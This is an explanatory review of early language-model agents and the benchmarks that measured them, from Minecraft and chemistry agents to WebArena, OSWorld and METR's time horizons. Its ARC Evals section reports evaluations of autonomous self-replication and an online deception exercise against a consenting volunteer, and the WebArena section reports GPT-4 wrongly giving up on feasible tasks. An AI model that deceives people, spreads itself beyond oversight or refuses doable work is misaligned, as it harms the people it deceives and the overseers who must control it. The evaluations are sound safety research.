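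GPT-4 supplied knowledge of Minecraft, chose sensible tasks, and wrote code that it could debug. It made some mistakes about the game, such as proposing copper swords, which did not exist, and trying to burn cobblestone as fuel. But its knowledge was good enough that Wang and colleagues treated a Minecraft encyclopedia as optional. Minecraft is a favourable test for a model trained on web text because so many people have written guides to it.

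### Coscientist

Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous chemical research with large language models*, gave GPT-4 four commands it could use to search the web, run Python code, look up equipment documentation and run an experiment. They called the system Coscientist and tried it on six kinds of task, only some of which involved real chemicals.

In one test, without any lab work, Coscientist had to describe how to make seven common compounds. The researchers graded each answer from 1 to 5, with 3 as the lowest pass. GPT-4 with web search scored 5 in every trial for four compounds, including aspirin and paracetamol. It was also the only system to pass on ibuprofen, though it did worse than some models without web access on two simpler compounds. The researchers acknowledged that the grading was subjective.

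The most substantial physical test involved two well-known reactions that join molecules using a palladium catalyst. The researchers provided a pipetting robot and prepared solutions. Coscientist read about the reactions online, chose suitable ingredients from those available, calculated the amounts and wrote the robot's program. At first it used the wrong name for a command on the robot's heating and shaking module, which came out after GPT-4's training data ended. It then consulted the documentation, corrected the program and ran it successfully. Laboratory analysis found the intended product of both reactions, which shows that they took place but not that they were efficient.

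People moved the plates of samples by hand, but Boiko and colleagues say that "no human decision-making was involved" in this experiment. That was not true of all their experiments. In another, Coscientist had to use measurements of absorbed light to work out which of three wells held red, yellow and blue liquid. It wrote the right analysis only after a prompt asked it to think about how different colours absorb light. Coscientist also wrote code for a commercial laboratory to analyse a caffeine sample. The code ran without errors, but the experiment was flawed because the instrument injected an air bubble along with the sample.

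GPT-4 was good at fixing its programs when the computer's output showed what was wrong. In an example from *Emergent autonomous scientific research capabilities of large language models* (Boiko, MacKnight and Gomes, 2023), an April preprint of this work, GPT-4 wrote a program that relied on a mathematics package that was not installed. It rewrote the program without the package, and when the new version printed nothing, it revised the program again to display the answer.

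The final task was to find the conditions that gave a reaction the highest yield. Coscientist ran no new reactions for this. It proposed conditions, and the scaffold looked up the yield in a published dataset that covered every combination. If $y_i$ is the yield on turn $i$, $\bar{y}$ the average yield in the dataset and $y_{\max}$ the highest, the score was

$$\frac{y_i - \bar{y}}{y_{\max} - \bar{y}}$$

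A score of 0 equals the average result of choosing at random, and 1 is the best possible. GPT-4's choices improved over 20 turns, and it did better than Bayesian optimization, a standard statistical method for choosing the next experiment. GPT-3.5 could hardly play because it so often failed to write its answer in the required format. Boiko and colleagues could not rule out that GPT-4's training data included the datasets. They argued that its first guesses would have been better if it had, which is reasonable but not conclusive.

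### ChemCrow

ChemCrow relied more on specialized software for the chemistry. The system, described in *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools* (Bran, Cox and colleagues, 2024), gave GPT-4 a ReAct-style prompt and 18 tools, which could look up a molecule's price, check for patents, predict a reaction's outcome or plan a complete synthesis.

When a user asked for an insect repellent, ChemCrow chose the common repellent DEET, obtained a synthesis plan and sent it to RoboRXN, IBM's robotic laboratory. It also ran syntheses of three known catalysts, and all four syntheses produced the expected compounds. By default, the tool that started the robot prompted the user for permission first.

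The synthesis plans came from IBM's neural networks, which were trained specifically on chemistry. Bran and colleagues acknowledge that a person using the same tools separately would get "likely the same result". GPT-4 chose the targets, passed information from one tool to the next and repaired plans that the robot's software rejected, for instance because they used too little solvent. A person usually has to make such repairs, so GPT-4 saved work, but the repairs took much less chemical knowledge than planning the syntheses would have.

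ChemCrow also helped to find a new chromophore, a molecule that absorbs light of a particular colour. A user told it to train a statistical model on existing data and propose a molecule with peak absorption at 369 nanometres. The molecule, once made, had its peak at 336 nanometres, which was not especially close to the target.

Four expert chemists compared ChemCrow with GPT-4 alone on 14 tasks. *A review of large language models and autonomous agents in chemistry* reports scores of 9.24 out of 10 for ChemCrow and 4.79 for GPT-4. The experts preferred GPT-4 alone on some easy tasks, such as describing the synthesis of paracetamol, where it could give a fuller answer from memory.

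Bran and colleagues also had a language model grade the answers, and it gave higher scores to GPT-4 without tools. The grader scored fluent, complete-looking answers highly and missed factual errors that the chemists caught. This limits what we can conclude from the success of Voyager's checker. GPT-4 could confirm that a shovel was in an inventory, but a model that lacks the chemical knowledge to answer a question may also be unable to check an answer to it.

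*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) distinguishes automating the research process from making a conceptual discovery. Coscientist's two reactions and ChemCrow's four syntheses were examples of automation, because chemists already knew how to make the products.

### Generative Agents

In *Generative Agents*, Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) studied whether characters driven by a language model could behave coherently over a long period. They created a town called Smallville with homes, shops, a college and a café, and gave each of its 25 residents a one-paragraph biography. The simulation covered two days of game time.

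Two days of experience would not fit in the model's context, so the scaffold recorded everything a character observed and retrieved only what seemed useful at each moment. It ranked memories by

$$\text{score} = \text{recency} + \text{importance} + \text{relevance}$$

with each term rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Recency fell by 0.5% for every game hour since the scaffold had last retrieved the memory. GPT-3.5 rated importance from 1 to 10 when the memory formed, so that tidying a room got a 2 and asking someone on a date got an 8. Relevance measured how close the memory was in meaning to the current situation.

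Two or three times a day, the scaffold also prompted the model to draw general conclusions from recent memories, such as that a student was devoted to his research. Park and colleagues call these reflections. The model planned each character's day in broad outline and then divided it into steps of 5 to 15 minutes. Without a plan, a character might eat lunch at noon, at 12:30 and again at 1:00, because each decision seemed reasonable on its own.

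In the best-known result, Park and colleagues gave one character, Isabella, the intention to hold a Valentine's Day party. She invited people and decorated the café, and by the end 13 of the 25 residents, including Isabella, knew about the party. Of the 12 who had heard about it from her or others, five came. Three of the absentees said they were busy. The other four said they were interested but had never put the party in their plans, which shows how easily an intention could get lost between prompts.

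To measure believability, Park and colleagues interviewed the characters and had 100 people rank the answers. They converted the rankings into ratings similar to those used in chess:

| Who answered | Rating |
|---|---|
| Full system | 29.89 |
| Without reflections | 26.88 |
| Without reflections or plans | 25.64 |
| Human crowdworkers playing the characters | 22.95 |
| Without any recorded memories | 21.21 |

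Memory made the answers much more believable. But all the reduced versions answered questions about two days that the full system had run, so the comparison does not measure how well they would have got through those days themselves. The crowdworkers were also a modest standard, and Park and colleagues did not present them as the best that people could do.

The characters rarely invented whole events, but they added details and sometimes retrieved only part of a memory. One character remembered planning to discuss the election at the party but was unsure whether there was a party. Others walked into shops after closing time. The characters were also unusually polite and agreeable, which Park and colleagues attributed to the model's instruction training. The simulation took several days to run and cost thousands of dollars.

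None of this tested whether the agents could succeed at tasks. When a character made coffee, the scaffold prompted the language model for the coffee machine's new state, and the model output that it was brewing. Unlike Minecraft, the simulation had no independent rules that could make the attempt fail. Generative Agents is therefore good evidence that a chat model with an external memory can play a consistent role for two simulated days, but almost no evidence that it could do difficult work in that time.

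### How much of the autonomy was in the scaffold?

*Ghost in the Minecraft* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives the best measurement of the scaffold's contribution. Its agent's software had much more of the game built in than Voyager's. To obtain an item, the software looked up its recipe and the relevant encyclopedia text, and GPT-3.5 listed the materials and tools required. The software repeated this for each of these until there was nothing left to look up, then put all the subgoals in a workable order. A language model planned how to reach each subgoal using actions such as "explore", "mine" and "craft", which hand-written scripts carried out.

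This agent obtained a diamond in 67.5% of 40 games, each limited to ten minutes of play. Over all its tests it obtained every one of 262 items at least once. Zhu and colleagues then measured how performance grew as they added parts of the scaffold:

| Scaffold | Stone pickaxe | Iron pickaxe | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner and scripted actions only | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Adding division into subgoals | 67.5% | 2.5% | 0% |
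| Adding feedback on actions | 77.5% | 20% | 5% |
| Adding recipes and encyclopedia text | 100% | 57.5% | 35% |
| Adding memory of successful plans | 100% | 95% | 67.5% |

Feedback and memory are general techniques, but the recipes and scripts were specific to Minecraft. Adding the written knowledge alone raised the success rate for diamonds from 5% to 35%. Zhu and colleagues argue that their results show the limits of reinforcement learning, since the best earlier agent found diamonds in only 20% of games. But that agent had to learn to play from screen pixels, using a keyboard and mouse, while theirs received the positions of nearby blocks as data. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence that a convenient interface helps than it is evidence against training.

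Voyager also depended heavily on its model, and found far fewer items when GPT-3.5 wrote the code. But the model and the scaffold don't contribute fixed shares of the result, because a scaffold can make up for what a model lacks. GPT-3.5 could do well at finding diamonds when software supplied the recipes and scripts, while GPT-4 could recall many of the recipes and write its own programs.

The scaffold still mattered with newer models. *Orak* (2025), a set of tests based on video games, also used Mineflayer for Minecraft. GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, scored 71 with a scaffold that stored successful programs and 50 with one that only reflected and planned. The best models in the test, including o3-mini, which had reasoning training, scored 75, but none of these could make the two hardest items.

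Voyager and the chemistry agents each worked in a narrow domain that people had written about extensively. Their developers had reduced seeing and moving to text and commands, and when a command failed, the software usually returned an explanation. Within those limits, the agents acted autonomously. Voyager chose its own tasks for 160 rounds, and Coscientist worked out which ingredients to combine without being told. But people had already decided what the agents could do and how they would find out what had happened. AutoGPT's users mostly lacked this groundwork. *Accelerating Catalyst Materials Discovery With Large Artificial Intelligence Models*, a review of AI in catalysis, similarly describes most work with language models in that field as proofs of concept that depend on constrained tasks, carefully selected tools and substantial human oversight.

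Even AutoGPT's results in Minecraft depended on this kind of preparation. Wang and colleagues found no existing language-model agent that could play the game without modification, so they rebuilt AutoGPT, ReAct and Reflexion to work with Voyager's interface. AutoGPT made iron tools only after specialists had connected its general-purpose loop to the game.

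## How did chat-model agents score on general tests of web and computer use?

Voyager, Coscientist and ChemCrow were each tailored in detail to one setting. Between July 2023 and April 2024, four research groups tested similar models on many kinds of computer task, with a simple loop around the model and little tailoring. On the three tests with a plain success rate, GPT-4 completed 12% to 15% of the tasks, while people completed 72% to 92%.

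### The four tests

*AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) tested 27 models on 1,091 tasks in eight environments. These were ALFWorld's household games, the simulated shop WebShop, a Linux terminal, a database, a large store of linked facts, saved web pages, a card game, and puzzles solved by asking yes-or-no questions. One terminal task was to count the users whose home directories were outside the standard /home folder, and software compared the model's answer with the known one.

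Some environments measured success differently, for example by battles won in the card game, so Liu and colleagues combined the results into a relative score:

$$\text{overall score} = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8}\frac{s_i}{\bar{s}_i}$$

Here $s_i$ is the model's score in environment $i$, and $\bar{s}_i$ is the average score of all 27 models there. An average model gets 1. GPT-4 scored 4.01, about four times the average, but this doesn't show what share of the tasks it solved. Its results in individual environments ranged from 17% progress on the puzzles to 78% success in the household games.

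*WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tests agents on working copies of an online shop, a discussion forum, a code-hosting site, and the pages a shop owner uses to manage a store, along with a map and an offline Wikipedia. It has 812 tasks, written from 241 templates. One task is to find out when the user last bought shampoo, which requires searching past orders. Software checks such answers for an exact match or for required words, and GPT-4 judges those that allow freer phrasing. When a task changes something on a site, a program inspects the site itself. For example, if the agent has to ask a forum whether a car is necessary in New York, the program finds the latest post and checks its text and where it was posted.

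GAIA (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) consists of 466 questions with short, definite answers, sorted into three levels by the number of steps and tools a person needed to answer them. An easy question asks how many patients enrolled in a 2018 clinical trial on acne, according to a US government website (the answer is 90). Harder questions can involve several websites, images or spreadsheets. The scoring software accepts only a near-exact match to the correct answer.

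*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on a complete Ubuntu desktop, with programs such as a web browser, a spreadsheet and an image editor. The agent writes short pieces of code that move the mouse and press keys. The benchmark has 369 tasks and uses 134 different functions to check the results. For example, if the task is to delete Amazon's cookies from the browser, a script retrieves the browser's cookie data and looks for any that remain.

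The table gives the original results.

| Test | Tasks | Best GPT-4 result | Other models at the time | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentBench (2023) | 1,091 | 4.01 (average model = 1) | Claude 2: 2.49; GPT-3.5: 2.32; best open-weight model: 0.96 | none reported |
| WebArena (2023) | 812 | 14.41% | GPT-3.5: 8.75%; Google's PaLM 2: 5.05% | 78.24% |
| GAIA (2023) | 466 | 15%, with tools chosen by a person | GPT-4 Turbo without tools: 7% | 92% |
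| OSWorld (2024) | 369 | 12.24% | GPT-4o: 11.36%; Gemini 1.5 Pro: 7.79%; Claude 3 Opus: 6.72% | 72.36% |

These scores are long out of date. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reported 64.8% for Claude Opus 4 on GAIA's public questions, and by August 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 86.0% on a repaired version of OSWorld, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*. OSWorld and WebArena also have harder successors. Claude Opus 5 leads Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* ranking, with 44.33% of tasks fully completed. The best result reported in *WebArena-Pro* (Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) is 62.3%, shared by agents using GPT 6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5.

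The human scores come from small and rather different groups. Five graduate students in computer science tried 170 of the WebArena tasks, averaging just under two minutes per task. Xie and colleagues gave 100 WebArena tasks to their own students, who completed 88%, ten points more than in the original study. The OSWorld figure comes from computer science students who had not used the software before and took a median of 112 seconds per task. GAIA's 92% is somewhat inflated because it comes from the annotators who checked the questions, and Mialon and colleagues repaired or removed ambiguous questions.

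None of these tests measured long projects. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) describes the tasks in WebArena and the first OSWorld as "mostly short and narrow". Even GAIA's hardest questions took people only about 18 minutes. Longer tasks were harder for everyone, but especially for the models. On OSWorld tasks that took a person more than three minutes, success rates fell to 50% for the students and 5% for GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images.

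### Proprietary and open-weight models

AgentBench tested 19 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and eight proprietary ones. The open-weight models averaged 0.51, and the proprietary models averaged 2.15. The weakest proprietary model, an older OpenAI model called text-davinci-002, scored 1.25, still higher than the best open-weight model's 0.96.

Size is an obvious explanation but hard to test, because Liu and colleagues left out open-weight models with more than 70 billion parameters and the companies did not disclose the sizes of their own models. Comparing open-weight models with each other is more informative. Meta's Llama 2 came in three sizes. Vicuna was made by training the Llama 2 base model on people's conversations with ChatGPT, and Code Llama was a version of Llama 2 with extra training on program code.

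| Parameters | Llama 2 chat | Vicuna | Code Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 0.34 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| 13 billion | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| 34 billion | not tested | not tested | 0.96 |
| 70 billion | 0.78 | not tested | not tested |

Llama 2 scored much higher with 13 billion parameters than with 7 billion, but hardly any higher with 70 billion. This surprised Liu and colleagues, who reran the experiment and got the same result. They suggest that the largest model was trained on too little text for its size, since it was trained on the same two trillion tokens as the 13-billion model.

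AgentBench also argues from Vicuna's lead over Llama 2 that high-quality instruction training is key to performance as an agent. If so, training on ordinary conversations would have improved that performance without any examples of multi-step action. But the lead depends entirely on the yes-or-no puzzles, where all three Llama 2 chat models scored zero. Most models did badly on these puzzles, so the formula for the overall score gives each point there a lot of weight. Without the puzzles, Llama 2 would be slightly ahead of Vicuna at 7 billion parameters and clearly ahead at 13 billion. Code training had mixed effects. At both sizes, Code Llama did much better than Llama 2 in the shopping task but scored zero in the card game.

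Many runs also ended because a model broke the rules for output. Across all the models, 53% of database runs ended with a reply in the wrong format, and 64% of household games ended with an action that was not on the permitted list. A model can fail this way even if its plan is good. The format made a large difference for Vicuna, which had bought nothing from WebShop inside AutoGPT. In AgentBench, which had a simpler format, the 13-billion-parameter version averaged 41.7 points out of 100 in the same shop.

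Nearly all the open-weight models had some instruction training, so a lack of it can't explain why they scored lower than the proprietary models. The proprietary models probably benefited from both better base models and more thorough instruction training, but AgentBench cannot separate the two effects.

### Scaffolds, memory and sight

GPT-4's scores also depended on the software around it. In AgentBench it won 78% of 50 household games with a simple ReAct-style prompt, but it had won fewer than half of such games inside AutoGPT. AutoGPT did even worse on GAIA, correctly answering 14.4% of the easiest questions, compared with 9.1% for GPT-4 without tools. At the second level AutoGPT got 0.4%, or one question out of 245, while GPT-4 without tools got 2.6%. Weighting the levels by their number of questions gives AutoGPT about 4.7% overall and plain GPT-4 about 4.2%. AutoGPT also averaged 7.6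 minutes per easy question, slightly longer than a person.

GPT-4 got its best GAIA score, 15%, with ChatGPT plugins that let it browse, read files or run code. A researcher chose the plugins for each question by hand, so the result is not fully autonomous. Mialon and colleagues describe it as an estimate of what GPT-4 could do if it had stable tools and selected them automatically.

The agents could also remember very little. In WebArena, the prompt contained the goal, the current page and the previous action, but nothing the model had read on earlier pages. One WebArena task is to find Pittsburgh's art museums on Wikipedia, plan a route between them on a map and write it into a file on another site. Without notes, the model would lose the list of museums once it left the Wikipedia page. AgentBench kept more of the history, but dropped the oldest messages once the text exceeded about 3,500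 tokens.

Desktop screens caused a similar problem. OSWorld could describe a screen through its accessibility tree, a structured list of buttons, text and other elements, designed for tools such as screen readers. The full tree could run to millions of tokens, so Xie and colleagues cut it down to the most useful elements. Even then, they needed 6,000 tokens to fit 90% of single screens. The main experiments gave the agent only the three most recent observations and actions. In a smaller test, a longer text history raised the success rate, but a longer history of screenshots alone did not.

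Models also struggled to work from screenshots on the desktop. GPT-4 reached its 12.24% using only the text of the tree, which included the coordinates of each element. GPT-4V scored 5.26% with screenshots alone and 12.17% with both screenshots and the tree. Xie and colleagues sampled 550 failed runs and found inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75% of them, often after the model had written a detailed and correct plan. In the terminal, where there is nothing to click, models could do tasks that people found hard, such as monitoring the processor for 30 seconds and reporting the results.

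Some desktop failures came from a lack of knowledge. When asked to reduce an image's brightness, the agent did not know which menu to use and tried menus at random until it ran out of steps. Small changes to the screen also made it fail more often. On 28 tasks where it had succeeded about half the time, moving or shrinking the windows, or cluttering the screen with other programs, cut its success rate by 60% to 80%.

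GPT-4 failed 86% of the tasks in WebArena, but trouble reading the screen cannot explain that score. The scaffold gave every link and button a number, so the model could write "click [1582]" without locating anything on the screen.

### Impossible tasks

WebArena and OSWorld both include impossible tasks to test whether an agent will recognize them. One WebArena task asks for the shop's phone number, which the site does not provide, so the correct answer is "N/A".

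Zhou and colleagues first included a sentence in the prompt telling the models to stop if a task seemed impossible, and GPT-4 wrongly gave up on 54.9% of the feasible tasks. Removing the sentence raised GPT-4's overall score from 11.70% to 14.41%. The published percentages imply that 36 of the 812 tasks were impossible, and that without the instruction GPT-4 completed 101 feasible tasks instead of 67 but recognized 12 fewer impossible ones.

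Impossible tasks also make very low scores hard to interpret. OSWorld has 30 of them, so an agent that immediately declared every task impossible would score 8.1%. No model outside OpenAI's GPT-4 family scored higher than that. Xie and colleagues noticed that some agents, including one based on Google's Gemini Pro, tended to give up easily, which earned them credit on the impossible tasks. GPT-4V's score is more trustworthy because the model recognized only about 17% of the impossible tasks and completed 13% of the others.

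### Grading errors

Later audits found that the checking software often rejected correct work. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) reviewed 23 WebArena runs by later agents that the software had marked as failures, and judged five successful. In one, the agent had correctly listed the five posts that recommended a single book. They also overturned 10 of 57 failure verdicts in OSWorld, eight because the agent had succeeded and two because the task was broken. These samples are small, and the true share of wrong failure verdicts in WebArena could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 42%.

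*WebChoreArena* (2025) reports a larger review, which started from the tasks that three newer agents had all failed. It found errors in the instructions, answers or grading of about 134 out of 684 tasks, and concluded that these would limit WebArena scores to around 80%. If a fifth of all the tasks were impossible to pass, GPT-4's score of 14.41% would rise to 18% on the remaining tasks, which would still leave most of the gap between GPT-4 and people. Some errors also helped the agents. According to *Surfer 2* (2025), the grading software for 176 WebArena tasks only checked for certain words, so a wrong answer that contained them could pass.

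The research group Epoch AI examined every task in a recent version of OSWorld and found serious errors in about 10%. In one, the agent must find rental cars at Boston's airport from the 10th to the 11th of next month, but the checker also requires a noon pickup, which isn't in the instructions. OSWorld's developers revised most of the instructions and checkers in July 2025 and have changed more since, so part of the rise from 12% to 86% may come from fairer tasks. Epoch AI also found that an agent could do about 15% of the tasks using only the terminal, and could replace much of the clicking in another 30% with short programs, so a high score does not necessarily show skill with a mouse.

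### Inconsistent success

GPT-4 was unreliable on WebArena. Zhou and colleagues found that, of 61 task templates on which the GPT models had some success, GPT-4 completed every version of the task for only four. For example, it could copy one named code project to the user's account, but not all the projects belonging to Facebook, which required repeating the same steps.

Zhou and colleagues suspected that training on dialogue partly caused these failures. In one run, GPT-4 typed "DMV area" into a search box and then kept typing it until it ran out of steps, although the page text showed that the phrase was already there. Such small differences in text rarely matter in a conversation. A chat model also learns to respond to the text it is given, so it gets little practice at exploring. This explanation fits the failures, but Zhou and colleagues did not test it by training a model differently.

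## How long a task could these agents finish unaided?

GPT-4's 14% score on WebArena depends as much on the test's tasks as on the model, and gives little idea of how long a task an agent could complete. ARC Evals, the evaluation team of the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, made an early attempt to measure this in 2023. That December the team became independent as METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), which now measures agents by how long the tasks they can complete take a person. By that measure, GPT-4 had a 50% chance of completing a software task that takes a skilled person four or five minutes.

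### The ARC Evals pilot

ARC Evals wanted to know whether an agent could survive and spread without human help. Such an agent would have to earn money, buy computing power, install itself on new machines and change its approach when something failed. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), call this ability autonomous replication and adaptation. They chose 12 tasks, most or all of which an agent with this ability should be able to do:

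- Four tasks involved finding information: a password stored on the agent's own machine, the ten most-read BBC articles of the day, a vote count on Wikipedia, and two people who had recently joined a company.
- Three required an unfamiliar tool or service. The agent had to set up a Bitcoin wallet, make a phone call through an online service, and count the dogs in a picture.
- Four involved AI software: installing the open language model GPT-J on a rented server, writing a new agent, making the agent restart automatically, and training a small model to handle longer texts.
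- The last was an exercise in online deception, with a volunteer who had agreed to be the target.

The researchers built four agents, all using the basic loop of thought, action and result.

| Agent | Model | Scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-simple | GPT-4, March 2023 release | Runs commands on a virtual machine and drops the oldest actions when the context is full |
| GPT-4-delegate | GPT-4, March 2023 release | Can also pass subtasks to new agents with an empty context, including one that browses the web |
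| GPT-4-early-delegate | GPT-4 before its release | Same as GPT-4-delegate |
| Claude-assistant | Claude 1.3 | Same features, with the prompt written as a conversation |

Each agent tried each task only once, for a total of 48 runs, so the study can't show how reliably an agent would succeed. A person judged whether the agent had completed the task, partly completed it or failed.

Human overseers also watched the runs. They checked actions that would affect the real world and sometimes replaced them with a simulation, but did not help the agents solve the tasks. In the deception exercise, for example, an overseer would intercept any email and play the volunteer. Overseers also corrected faults in the tools. In one run, the browsing tool listed parts of a page that were off the screen, so the overseer scrolled down for the agent, but the agent still failed the task.

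The agents completed only the easiest tasks. They often made plausible plans and carried out many of the steps, but could not overcome the difficulties that came up in complex tasks. In the deception exercise, one GPT-4 agent took more than a hundred actions across more than a dozen subtasks. It researched a different person with the volunteer's name and ended up repeatedly clicking the wrong part of a sign-up page.

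Claude failed in a more unusual way on the restart task, which required it to make sure that its scaffold would start again within five minutes if it ever stopped. Claude sensibly scheduled a script to run every five minutes, but it guessed incorrectly where the scaffold was stored. It then tried to test the script by stopping the scaffold. Kinniment and colleagues had put a dummy program on that machine, but if the real scaffold had been running there, Claude's command would have shut down the agent.

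The researchers concluded that all four agents were far from autonomous replication, and that casual users were highly unlikely to get these models close to it without fine-tuning. They did not extend this conclusion to larger models, better scaffolds or fine-tuned agents. Their results may slightly overstate the agents' abilities, because they had developed the browsing tool partly on the BBC task.

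OpenAI gave outside researchers early access to GPT-4 for safety testing, and discussed ARC Evals' work in the GPT-4 system card, a document about the model's abilities and risks. OpenAI then fine-tuned the model further to be more helpful and less harmful. The released version completed three more of the 12 tasks than the early version, and Kinniment and colleagues suggest this may be an example of general fine-tuning making a model a better agent. If so, some of GPT-4's autonomy came from its training as a chat model. But three tasks is a small difference when each agent attempted each task only once.

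An outside programmer soon reproduced the main result with a new agent that combined GPT-4 with a command line and a web browser on a laptop. This agent completed every task that the ARC Evals agents had completed. It also set up the Bitcoin wallet and partly succeeded at counting the dogs, but it did worse at installing GPT-J, which one of the original agents had partly done. The programmer used one prompt template for all the tasks, improved it for two or three hours while working through them, and had not tried the last three tasks when the results came out. The low scores were therefore not just a result of ARC Evals' code, although a few hours of work on the prompt and tools may have been enough to complete one or two more tasks.

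### Measuring tasks in human time

The pilot had no common unit for difficulty. Installing GPT-J is clearly harder than looking up a vote count, but the study could not show how much harder. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, solved this problem by timing people. They used 170 tasks from three sets:

- 66 single steps that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds
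- 97 tasks from HCAST, a collection that covers software, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, which take between 1 minute and 30 hours
- 7 machine-learning research problems from RE-Bench, each rated at 8 hours

| Example task | Time for a skilled person |
|---|---|
| Choose the shell script from a list of four file names | 3 seconds |
| Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia | 1 minute |
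| Fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation | 9 minutes |
| Write a program to convert data, working out the rules from examples | 56 minutes |
| Make a program for testing financial trades run 30 times faster | 8 hours |

The people were mostly contractors with about five years' experience in software, machine learning or cybersecurity. METR's own staff did the single steps. Together they made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours. The length of a task is normally the geometric mean of the times taken by successful attempts, which is the $n$th root of the product of the $n$ times. If three people took 4, 6 and 9 minutes, the task would count as 6 minutes, since $4 \times 6 \times 9 = 216 = 6^3$. The researchers estimated the length of 21 HCAST tasks themselves. All RE-Bench tasks counted as 8 hours, because people had that long to get the best score they could.

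Each agent then tried each task about eight times, and software marked each attempt as a success or a failure. For every agent, Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve that predicts the chance of success $p$ from the length of the task $t$:

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The fit gives two numbers for each agent. The first, $h$, is the 50% time horizon, because when $t = h$ the expression in brackets is zero and $\sigma(0) = 0.5$. The second, $\beta$, sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

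An agent might, for example, have a horizon of 5 minutes and a slope $\beta$ of 0.86, using natural logarithms. That slope is typical, since METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* gives an average of about 0.6 for base-2 logarithms, or about 0.87 for natural ones.

| Length of task | $\ln 5 - \ln t$ | Multiplied by 0.86 | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1.61 | 1.38 | 80% |
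| 5 minutes | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 15 minutes | −1.10 | −0.94 | 28% |
| 1 hour | −2.48 | −2.14 | 11% |

The same formula can be written in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \left(\frac{h}{t}\right)^{\beta}$$

Doubling the length of a task multiplies the odds of success by $2^{-0.86}$, or about 0.55. An 80% chance means odds of 4, so the 80% horizon is $h \times (1/4)^{1/\beta}$, which is 1 minute in this example.

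Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* defines a model's score correctly, but also misleadingly describes it as based on the longest task the model can complete. The agent in the example would complete about one in nine hour-long tasks and fail one in five that take a minute.

### The horizons of the 2023 and 2024 models

METR has published two sets of estimates for these models. The original set used the 170 tasks, and the current set, from METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, applies the same method to about 230 tasks. In the table, the original horizons of GPT-3.5, the first GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo are METR's figures as listed in *AI Doubling Rate*, and the other original horizons come from Kwa and colleagues.

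| Model | Released | Average success on HCAST | Original 50% horizon | Current 50% horizon | Current 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 1% | 36 seconds | not re-estimated | not re-estimated |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 23% | 5 minutes | 4 minutes | 37 seconds |
| GPT-4, later version | November 2023 | 30% | 9 minutes | 4 minutes | 34 seconds |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | 25% | 6 minutes | 4 minutes | 29 seconds |
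| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 23% | 7 minutes | 3 minutes | 37 seconds |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 30% | 9 minutes | 6 minutes | 57 seconds |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 38% | 18 minutes | 11 minutes | 1 minute |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, updated | October 2024 | 46% | 29 minutes | 20 minutes | 2 minutes |

The biggest jump was from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. The GPT-3.5 in the table is a related model, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, because OpenAI no longer offered the originals. It got 95% of the single-step tasks right but only 1% of the HCAST tasks, while GPT-4 got 98% and 23%. GPT-3.5 could therefore usually choose the right file or finish a line of code, but could almost never complete a whole task. Some of this gap comes from knowledge, since many HCAST tasks need more expertise than the single steps do.

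Progress then slowed for over a year. Current estimates put the horizon at 4 minutes for the first GPT-4 and 6 minutes for GPT-4o, released 14 months later. The first Claude 3.5 Sonnet almost doubled GPT-4o's horizon within weeks, and its October update almost doubled the horizon again. Kwa and colleagues suggest that growth since 2024 may partly reflect training models to take many actions in sequence. If so, the two Claude 3.5 Sonnet models may not belong with the earlier chat models.

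All eight models used the same simple scaffold, modular-public, for the longer tasks. It follows the ReAct pattern, lets the model run Python code and Linux commands one at a time, and trims the text when it gets too long for the context. The researchers used a plain prompt for the single steps. They gave OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1, different scaffolds because these models seemed to struggle with using tools and with "generally acting as an agent". This suggests that, at least at first, reasoning training did not automatically make a model good at working as an agent.

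Using the same scaffold makes the comparison fairer, but not completely fair. Kwa and colleagues spent two to three weeks of an engineer's time getting good performance from the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and made at most minor changes for the other models in the table. This extra work could explain part of Sonnet's lead over GPT-4o. The researchers regard their results as a reasonable lower bound on what the models could do.

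### How precise the estimates are

METR's confidence intervals often extend by a factor of two in both directions, according to its *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). An interval that wide would put GPT-4's time horizon between 2 and 8 minutes, and the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet's between about 5 and 22. *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR* argues from such overlaps that METR's test fails to separate these two models, even though Claude 3.5 Sonnet was obviously more capable.

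The order of two models can be fairly certain even when their exact time horizons are not, because the errors for different models are not independent. Kwa and colleagues point out that an unusually easy or hard sample of tasks shifts every model's horizon in the same direction. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also had a much higher average score than GPT-4 on the same HCAST tasks, 38% against 23%. The order is less certain for models that are closer together. For example, the original estimates put GPT-4 Turbo ahead of the first GPT-4, while the current ones put it slightly behind.

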